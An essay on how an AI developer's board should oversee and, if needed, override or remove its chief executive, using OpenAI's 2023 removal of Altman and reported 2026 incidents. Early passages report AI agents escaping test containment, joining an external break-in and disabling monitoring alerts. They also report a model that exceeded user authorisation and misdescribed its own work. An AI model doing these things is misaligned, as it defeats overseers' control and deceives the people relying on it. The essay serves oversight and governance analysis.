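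California sued OpenAI in November. The state claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

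A real break-in by hundreds of uncontrolled agents counts as at least "serious". Whether it counts as "catastrophic" depends on what similar agents could do next time. A director could reasonably conclude from eighty incidents that another escape is likely, but those incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a disastrous escape is.

Altman's fault is harder to determine. The complaint names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company as defendants, but not him. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. His fault depends heavily on whether people at OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, and on who those people were. The law can treat a company as knowing something because an engineer knows it, even if the chief executive does not.

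The public facts fit several accounts of Altman's role. He may not have known about the warning signs, in which case the board has a reporting problem and possibly an incompetent chief executive, but not a dishonest one. He may have known and told the directors, who agreed to carry on, in which case they share the responsibility. If he knew and didn't tell them, he concealed at least a serious danger, and according to the table they should suspend him while someone investigates. If he allowed tests that broke a rule the board had adopted, he defied the board. Nothing public establishes that he concealed anything from the directors or defied them.

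The directors could find out far more than outsiders. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reported in September that the Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, makes the final decision on releasing new models. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) took OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers as a sign that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

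Those dismissals might bear on concealment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI repeated its denial and, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, alleged a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. Firing them to keep warnings from the directors would be a grave matter, but the public evidence does not show that this happened, or that Altman made the decision.

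Another dispute is over whether OpenAI has disbanded the team that assesses whether its models could cause catastrophes. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had done so in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. A director could settle the question quickly by asking who now does the work and whom they report to.

Altman's public conduct since the attack looks more like cooperation than defiance. On 12 September he promised to give outside evaluators more access. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported in November that the company was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.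 Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which Altman and Brockman say the September pause in training and testing put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is better evidence of cooperation than the essay because the company gave something up for it.

On the public record, the table supports an override and an investigation, but not removal. The directors should insist that tests stop whenever nobody can show that the agents are contained, and should find out what Altman knew before July. The formula also weighs against removal. If the danger comes largely from a leaky test environment, a new chief executive would inherit the same environment and agents, and r would be low until someone repaired the environment.

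An override does not require proof of danger. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down for that reason. It would be much harder to defend dismissing a chief executive because nobody could rule out that he was reckless.

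### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it decided not to, because the model, in the company's words, "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and had not always accurately disclosed what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in describing its own work to them.

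A model that acts beyond its permission and then misreports what it did could cause serious harm if millions of people rely on it. But nobody has reported that Altman and the directors disagreed about the release. He may have proposed the delay himself, accepted it from his safety staff, or argued against it until the committee overruled him. In the last case, the table would recommend an override because the disagreement involved serious danger, and Altman would have complied with that override.

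If he had tried to get the model released by giving the committee a flattering summary of the tests, the delay would not excuse him, because the attempt would still be concealment. The directors would also have to wonder which earlier releases he had described in the same way. They could check by comparing the summary they received with the testers' original results.

Blocking a public release also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If much of the danger arises before release, a board that votes only on releases has chosen an override with a low r, even if the chief executive obeys every vote.

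## The OpenAI removal of November 2023

The public knows far more about how Altman treated OpenAI's directors in 2023 than about his part in the incidents of 2026, because most of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Their testimony is mainly about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them, and very little of it describes an argument over how dangerous a model was.

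### Six directors

In November 2023 six people sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company that built and sold the models. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. Helen Toner worked on strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

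The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Any four of the six directors could therefore remove the other two from the board and dismiss Altman as chief executive.

The board shrank from nine directors to six during 2023, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. This reduced the majority needed to remove Altman from five votes to four, including Sutskever's own. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

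### The memo

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his concerns about Altman. D'Angelo, or perhaps all three outside directors, then asked Sutskever for screenshots to support them.

Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to only the three outside directors, using disappearing email because he worried about leaks. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

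Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had checked very little of what she told him. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He named several people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them, and he hadn't thought of speaking to them himself.

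He also had a possible grievance, since press reports said that Altman had reduced his role at the company in October 2023. That can't be the whole explanation, because by his own account he had wanted Altman gone long before then.

More documents became public in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." The magazine reported that the dossier compiled for the board was about seventy pages long, so it presumably contained more than Sutskever's memo. Amodei left OpenAI almost three years before the removal. If he independently described the same behaviour, the claim of a long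 pattern is more believable, though he and Sutskever both later founded competitors of OpenAI.

### Five days in November

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call on Friday 17 November, shortly before the public did. The directors announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

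Altman testified that the dismissal took him completely by surprise and that the directors told him little more than they told everyone else. He called it an "incredible betrayal," according to Quartz. McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup."

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no advance notice of the dismissal and never got a full explanation, although he asked for one, according to The Wealth Advisor. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft first asked whether the directors had found something like fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation. When they gave no clear answer, Nadella guessed that the cause was jealousy or poor communication.

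That weekend some directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he didn't know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest that Toner was too close to Anthropic. The connection is remote. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation also associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The merger talks began after the dismissal, so they are weak evidence that anyone dismissed Altman to help a rival, though they may explain why some employees distrusted the board.

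Sutskever also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. After that, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories accused the board of providing no evidence against Altman and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. More than 500 people had signed when the letter was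 published, and the total later reached 745 of about 770 employees. Murati and Sutskever both signed.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

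### Was it a safety disagreement?

The later testimony gives little support to early press reports that attributed Altman's removal to a split between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared the technology. According to one report, staff had warned the board about a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning called Q*. Shear, whom the directors chose as chief executive, denied at the time that they had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety.

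Toner testified that the removal had "no one single cause." She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Murati, whose screenshots filled much of the memo, said her criticism was "completely management related."

Sutskever came closer to giving a safety reason. At the trial he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal," including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, WEVE reported. But this is a claim about what dishonesty and infighting do to a company, not a disagreement with Altman over what test results showed.

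Altman and Sutskever disagreed with Toner in October 2023 after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and supported the idea at least once. A month later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

### The concealment allegations

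The directors' most serious complaints were that Altman kept things from them or told them things that were untrue.

The best-supported of these is about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. McCauley and Zilis, who was a director at the time, also testified that Altman had not told the board about the launch. Zilis said the board voiced "extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

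Three sworn accounts make it likely that Altman told the board nothing. They do not establish that any rule required him to tell the directors, or that he expected them to object. If he simply didn't think to tell them, he showed poor judgment but was not concealing anything.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner also alleged that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She was not under oath and was defending her own vote. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified more generally at the trial that the directors worried about potential conflicts of interest Altman had not disclosed. Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake, such as the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. But the lawyers' raising these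 dealings in 2026 does not show that the directors knew about them in 2023.

The next allegation is about safety reviews. OpenAI had an internal group, the deployment safety board, that examined models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

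Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she can't know whether Altman lied or had misunderstood Kwon. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon before putting the story in his memo as an example of lying. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew, but he had relied on Murati.

In the podcast Toner also said that Altman had given inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If he gave it to the directors, this is a more serious charge than Murati's, because they needed accurate information to judge safety and had few other ways to get it. But the public evidence for this charge is weaker, since it is largely Toner's unsworn account.

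NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified about a further incident. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4, an earlier model, in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. Because the release was Microsoft's action, it counts against Altman only if he knew about it and failed to tell the directors, or had approved it in breach of OpenAI's rules.

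The last allegation relates to Toner's article. McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Removing a director took four votes. If Brockman and Sutskever both agreed with Altman, they needed only one more, so McCauley's supposed support could have decided the matter. McCauley knows what she wanted, but unless she was present for the conversation, she must have learned what Altman said from someone else.

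### His management, and his answer

Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, that he undermined her as technology chief, and that he created chaos. McCauley told the court that the directors had "buckets of concerns," according to Piedmont Exedra, and were hearing of a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Toner said in 2024 that two executives had reported psychological abuse to the board.

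Some of the memo's examples are weaker than its first page suggests. Sutskever accused Altman of lying because Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This could have been deceit or a manager's reluctance to say no. Sutskever also faulted Altman's handling of Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. This complaint was about indecision, since Sutskever explained in his deposition that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demands.

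Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive despite her criticism of him. She testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart.

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. These general denials do not rebut Murati's story about Kwon.

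These witnesses all have something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that went badly, and Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI. But when Sutskever testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which makes his criticism of its chief executive somewhat more credible.

Much of the four accusers' evidence came from one person, Murati, so their agreement does not prove them right. She gave Sutskever the screenshots and told him several of the stories, he put them in the memo, and Toner and McCauley read the memo before they voted. Sutskever's repetition of her account of the safety review does not make it stronger. The directors also had evidence that did not depend on Murati, such as their own experience of the ChatGPT launch.

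### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. They looked at the management problems that people had reported to the old board and at others the lawyers found themselves. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few-paragraph summary of their findings.

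WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him. They had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

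The review's main conclusion was that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." In other words, removal was permitted but not required. The published findings do not establish whether it was justified.

Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported that the review found the board should not have fired Altman, but the summary does not go that far. The new directors endorsed rehiring him and expressed full confidence in him, but by then they knew that most of the staff had threatened to leave without him. Someone could consistently believe that the old board was right to dismiss Altman on Friday and that rehiring him on Tuesday was also right.

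WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately stated its reasons for removing Altman, so the directors did distrust his candour. Their distrust does not establish that he had misled them, and the summary contains no finding on whether he lied about the safety review, the startup fund or McCauley's views. As Gerut noted, it also doesn't explain what caused the loss of trust.

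The finding that product safety was not the reason for the removal can be consistent with the evidence about skipped reviews. The directors could have had no particular fear of GPT-4 Turbo and still have worried that Altman would mislead them about a more dangerous model later. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." On this reading, safety was a reason the directors cared about Altman's honesty, rather than the subject of their disagreement with him.

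It is hard to judge how much weight the review deserves because OpenAI never published a full report. According to the New Yorker, many employees and executives had expected a written one. Altman recalled that the incoming directors had received oral briefings about the findings, but someone involved in the review disputed this.

The reviewers' client was also not fully independent of Altman. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Molo showed texts at the trial from the weekend after the dismissal, in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed appointments to a new board, including Taylor's own. The texts do not show that WilmerHale's lawyers softened their findings, and Sutskever, whom they interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But outsiders have to trust the review's conclusion without seeing the evidence,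 and it comes from a board whose chair Altman helped choose. The judge partly granted Musk's request to exclude the review from the trial, according to the order that Reason (2026) published.

### What the reversal proves

Altman's return proves that the directors could not make his removal last. It says much less about whether their reasons were good.

Employees overwhelmingly signed the staff letter, but their signatures are limited evidence of support for Altman. They had not seen the memo, and one of their complaints was that the board had shown them no evidence. Many of those who knew more signed for reasons unrelated to the allegations. Sutskever, who had written the memo, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell said she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

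Employees also had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner said many of them feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter is still some evidence against the claim that his management had made the company unworkable, because hundreds of people who worked for him preferred him to the alternative.

Nadella asked the directors about the kinds of wrongdoing that would normally explain a sudden dismissal, and they told him of none. If they had clear proof that Altman had knowingly lied to them about safety, they would have had a strong incentive to show it to the company's largest investor. They may have stayed silent on legal advice or to protect Murati, who had supplied the evidence while still working for Altman. A simpler explanation is that they had many small pieces of evidence, but none that would have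 persuaded him on its own.

### Judged against the threshold

The next table applies the threshold for fault and danger to each allegation. It assumes the allegation is true, which no court has decided.

| Allegation | Best public evidence | Would it justify removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board about the ChatGPT launch | Sworn testimony of three former directors | Not alone; the board should require notice of launches |
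| He did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | Toner's unsworn statement | Not on safety grounds; it calls for a conflict-of-interest inquiry |
| He falsely told Murati that a model needed no safety review | Murati's sworn testimony | Only if he knew it was false, and had done similar things before or the model was seriously dangerous |
| He misinformed directors about safety processes | Toner's unsworn statement | Yes, if he did it knowingly and more than once |
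| He lied about McCauley's views to get Toner off the board | McCauley's sworn testimony | Probably, if he did it knowingly |
| He set executives against one another | Sworn testimony of Murati and Sutskever, and the memo | Possibly, as an ordinary management failure |

GPT-4 Turbo was an update to a model that the public was already using, so its release in 2023 was probably an ordinary danger. A single false statement about its review would therefore not be enough to justify removing Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a stricter view at the trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said that none was necessary. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board cannot accept this, even if the model turns out to be safe.

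Schizer was right that a lucky outcome would not excuse the conduct, since a chief executive who skips the review does not know whether the model is safe. But Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering a hypothetical question. Sutskever, who had made the same accusation, could not say whether the review had been skipped. The directors could also have refused to accept the conduct by halting the release until the safety board had examined the model and warning Altman in writing.

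The allegation about McCauley's views fits the threshold least well, because it does not concern a model. It may still be the most important. Directors can override a chief executive only while they have the votes, so a chief executive who lies to change who sits on the board weakens its ability to override him later. But if Altman had merely guessed wrong about what McCauley thought, the allegation would mostly fail.

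The allegations also have to be judged together, as Toner said the directors did. One contradiction between Altman and Kwon could be a misunderstanding. But if Altman also misled the directors about safety processes, hid a conflict of interest and misquoted one director to another, innocent explanations for all four are hard to believe. The table then supports removal even though no single danger was very large, because the directors would have had good reason to think they would not be told the truth about a larger one.

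The expected-value rule is less favourable to the board, which misjudged *s*, the chance that the removal would hold. Sutskever had thought the employees would not feel strongly either way. With the invented numbers from the worked example, a removal that has a 10% chance of holding is worth attempting only if the chance of harm is above 40%. The threshold is 4.4% when the removal will probably hold. The share of the harm that a successor would avert, *r*, was just as uncertain, because the board appointed two successors in three days and the first wanted Altman back.

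The removal would have been justified in principle if the main concealment allegations were true and the directors had a realistic plan for making it last. The public evidence does not establish that the allegations were true, and the events of that week strongly suggest that the directors had no such plan. The evidence they had on 17 November supported suspending Altman while someone investigated.

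The directors had a reason not to suspend Altman while they investigated. Sutskever expected Altman to make the inquiry disappear if he learned of it, and a suspended chief executive can rally his staff, as Demoulas tried to do at Market Basket. But Sutskever came to think that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation," and he remembered no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people he had named. Kwon could have told them in one conversation whether he had cleared the model. Asking him a week before a suspension might have alerted Altman, but the directors could have waited to ask until the day it began.

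## From first warning to final vote

Delaware law prescribes no procedure between a first warning about a chief executive and a vote on his removal. A sensible board secures the documents, checks the story with someone who does not report to him, takes independent legal and technical advice, and hears his side. If the problem is real, the directors put their requirements in writing with dates and override the disputed decision. If an override won't work, they suspend him before voting on removal. Most disputes should end before the suspension, because by then the directors will usually have the safety decision they wanted.

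Suppose a tester at an AI developer tells a director that a new model tried to copy itself out of its test environment, and that the chief executive left this out of his report to the board.

### Receiving the warning

The director should write down what the tester said and share it with the other outside directors within a day or so. She can promise to protect the tester's name, but she shouldn't promise to keep the warning itself secret, because then she could not act on it.

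This step fails if warnings reach the board only through the chief executive, or if he belongs to the group that receives them. OpenAI (2024) announced its board's new Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, with Altman as one of the four directors leading it. An employee worried about something Altman had done would probably not have reported it to that committee. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as its chair.

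It also fails if people who speak to directors lose their jobs and nobody can tell why.

### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They published their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees a week later, so the letter can't have caused the dismissals. But Balesni told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times reprinted, that he had already discussed a safety proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He and others at the company had written it in August, proposing that AI developers agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read.

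OpenAI said the dismissals were about secrecy. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, described a new technique in OpenAI's model Astra that made the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as the result of a leak. Its security team suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with him on Signal, a messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

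All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

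Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the disappearing messages make it harder for the researchers to show what they wrote. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the researchers but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. He also recalls that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Two similar disputes don't prove a pattern, since a company with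 valuable secrets will sometimes have good reason to fire people who talk to outsiders.

The directors can learn more than outsiders can. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote that they had contacted outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite." The directors know whether the claim about the board is true. They can also read the security team's file and interview the researchers directly, instead of relying on a summary from the managers the researchers had criticised.

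Whatever the true reason, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to approach a director. In a letter Zvi quotes, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help both sides, since the company could enforce them without seeming to punish an employee for giving a warning.

In the hypothetical case, the directors should tell the company's top lawyer that, until they have finished, nobody may dismiss or discipline a member of the testing team without the directors' approval. Covering the whole team protects the tester without identifying her.

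### Checking the story

The directors next need to preserve the test logs, emails and chat messages that would show what the model did and what the chief executive knew. They can do this openly, by ordering everyone to keep their records, or quietly, by having an outside firm copy the most important files first. The quiet method is safer if the chief executive might delete something, but it requires help from someone who runs the computer systems and won't tell him.

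Directors can also lose evidence through their own precautions. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email to prevent leaks. Giving the board's own lawyer a permanent copy would have preserved the memo while keeping it confidential.

The board also needs someone trustworthy to keep its records. At Market Basket, the corporate secretary, Andrea Batchelder, was Demoulas's personal lawyer, and she testified that she generally drafted the minutes to protect management. Laster pointed out that her draft minutes of the January 2025 meeting left out Demoulas asking the directors whether they would fire him, which her notes had recorded. The directors had already replaced her with their own lawyer for one private session.

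A warning is hard to corroborate because almost everyone at a company ultimately reports to its chief executive. The best sources are outside evaluators, people who have recently left, and the original test logs. If three engineers tell the same story, the directors should ask each of them how they know it, since all three may have heard it from the tester who raised the alarm.

Current employees may still talk if the investigators can protect them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the review of Altman's dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially with the investigators. An investigation without a confidential channel may find nothing because the people who know something are afraid to speak.

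The directors also need their own lawyers and a written statement of whom those lawyers represent. At Allegro, the energy-software company, Raymond Hood hired the law firm Baker Botts to advise on a dispute with investors. The engagement letter named a special committee as the client, but the board had never created that committee, and the firm prepared its advice for the full board. The firm later advised the other directors on removing Eldon Klaassen, the chief executive, who felt betrayed. After a trial, Laster had to decide who the client had been. He found that the firm had represented Hood and one other outside director, and had never represented Klaassen.

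The board needs a technical adviser who can read the test logs and has no stake in the release. It could hire an outside evaluator or appoint an expert as a director, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano. The adviser should report to the directors without management editing the findings first. METR, which took part in an OpenAI pilot that placed outside researchers inside the company, said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The good reasons a company may have for keeping secrets from the public don't apply to its own directors.

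### Hearing the chief executive

Once the documents are safe, the directors should ask the chief executive what happened, ideally starting with an open question such as how the model behaved in its containment tests. If he volunteers the copying attempt and explains why he thought it was minor, he probably wasn't hiding it. If he says the tests went well, the directors can show him the log and ask again.

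The chief executive may have a good explanation. The testers might have told the model to copy itself to see whether the barriers held, in which case the log records a successful test. A board that doesn't ask him about the log first might dismiss him over a misunderstanding he could have cleared up in ten minutes.

The hearing is going badly if the chief executive is more interested in who complained than in what the log records. It is also going badly if none of the directors can think of an answer that would change their minds, because they have then already decided.

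### Requirements with dates

If his answer doesn't satisfy the directors but they could still trust him, they should tell him in writing what has to change and by when. Jay Hachigian, one of Market Basket's outside directors, wrote a list of governance problems in August 2022. He and a colleague raised the items with Demoulas over the following year but never gave him the list. In 2024, before drawing up a second list, which the board did give Demoulas, Hachigian compared four options: accepting Demoulas's plans, selling the company, selling one family's stake, or replacing Demoulas soon. That comparison is worth copying because it makes directors consider what removal would achieve that a milder step would not.

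The 2024 list had flaws too. It set a progress meeting for 1 November, but the meeting was delayed to 9 January after Batchelder cited scheduling conflicts. At trial, witnesses disagreed about whether the list's items were orders or proposals. The directors could have avoided that dispute by voting on the list and calling its items requirements.

At the AI developer, the board might require that the outside evaluator receive the complete logs by Friday and that every failed containment test be reported to the directors within 24 hours. If Friday passes without the logs and the board only sends a reminder, the chief executive will reasonably conclude that the board's deadlines don't matter.

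### Override, suspension and vote

An override should state which decision it reverses and who will carry out the reversal. If the board blocks the release, it should send the order to both the chief executive and whoever controls the model's files. It should also define "release" broadly enough that the chief executive can't get around the order by giving the model to fifty customers as a preview.

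OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this duty the most important of 20 concessions that two state attorneys general obtained when the company restructured. The minutes of an override should therefore explain the danger and leave out any effect on revenue.

Suspension makes sense when the chief executive would evade an override, or when his presence would interfere with the investigation. The board also has to decide who else to suspend. When Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas, they also suspended two of his lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law, and a group of other executives ran the stores. Suspending too many people at an AI developer could leave nobody who knows how to operate its models safely.

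A suspended chief executive may keep giving orders. Demoulas and his two lieutenants got temporary phones soon after they were suspended and used them to talk to one another. Demoulas disclosed only his usual phone in the lawsuit, and the court had to order him to produce the records. An AI developer's board should at least cut off a suspended chief executive's access to the company's systems and tell staff in writing whose instructions to follow.

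The board should also state in the suspension letter when it will decide, since an indefinite suspension becomes a dismissal without a vote. The final vote needs a properly called meeting, a quorum and accurate minutes. The directors should invite the chief executive to respond to the investigation's findings before they vote. Market Basket's board invited Demoulas to the meeting at which it dismissed him, but he did not come. If the board dismisses the chief executive, it should appoint a successor or an interim at the same meeting, so that somebody is always in charge.

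### When to skip a step

A board can't always take these steps in order. If the model is due for release tomorrow, the directors should meet by phone tonight and block the release, then find out afterwards why the report left out the copying attempt. They are justified in acting on weak evidence when harm is imminent, because a block is easy to lift.

The risk that someone will destroy evidence justifies a much smaller exception. The directors can put off hearing the chief executive until they have copied the files, which may take a day or a weekend. After that, the risk no longer justifies keeping him uninformed.

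Likely retaliation is the hardest exception to judge. A chief executive who learns of an inquiry might fire the tester or rally the staff against the board. When Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas before investigating, they could cite the 2014 walkout as evidence of this risk. OpenAI's directors had only Sutskever's fears about what Altman would do. Those fears justified secrecy at first, but not dismissing Altman without hearing from him.

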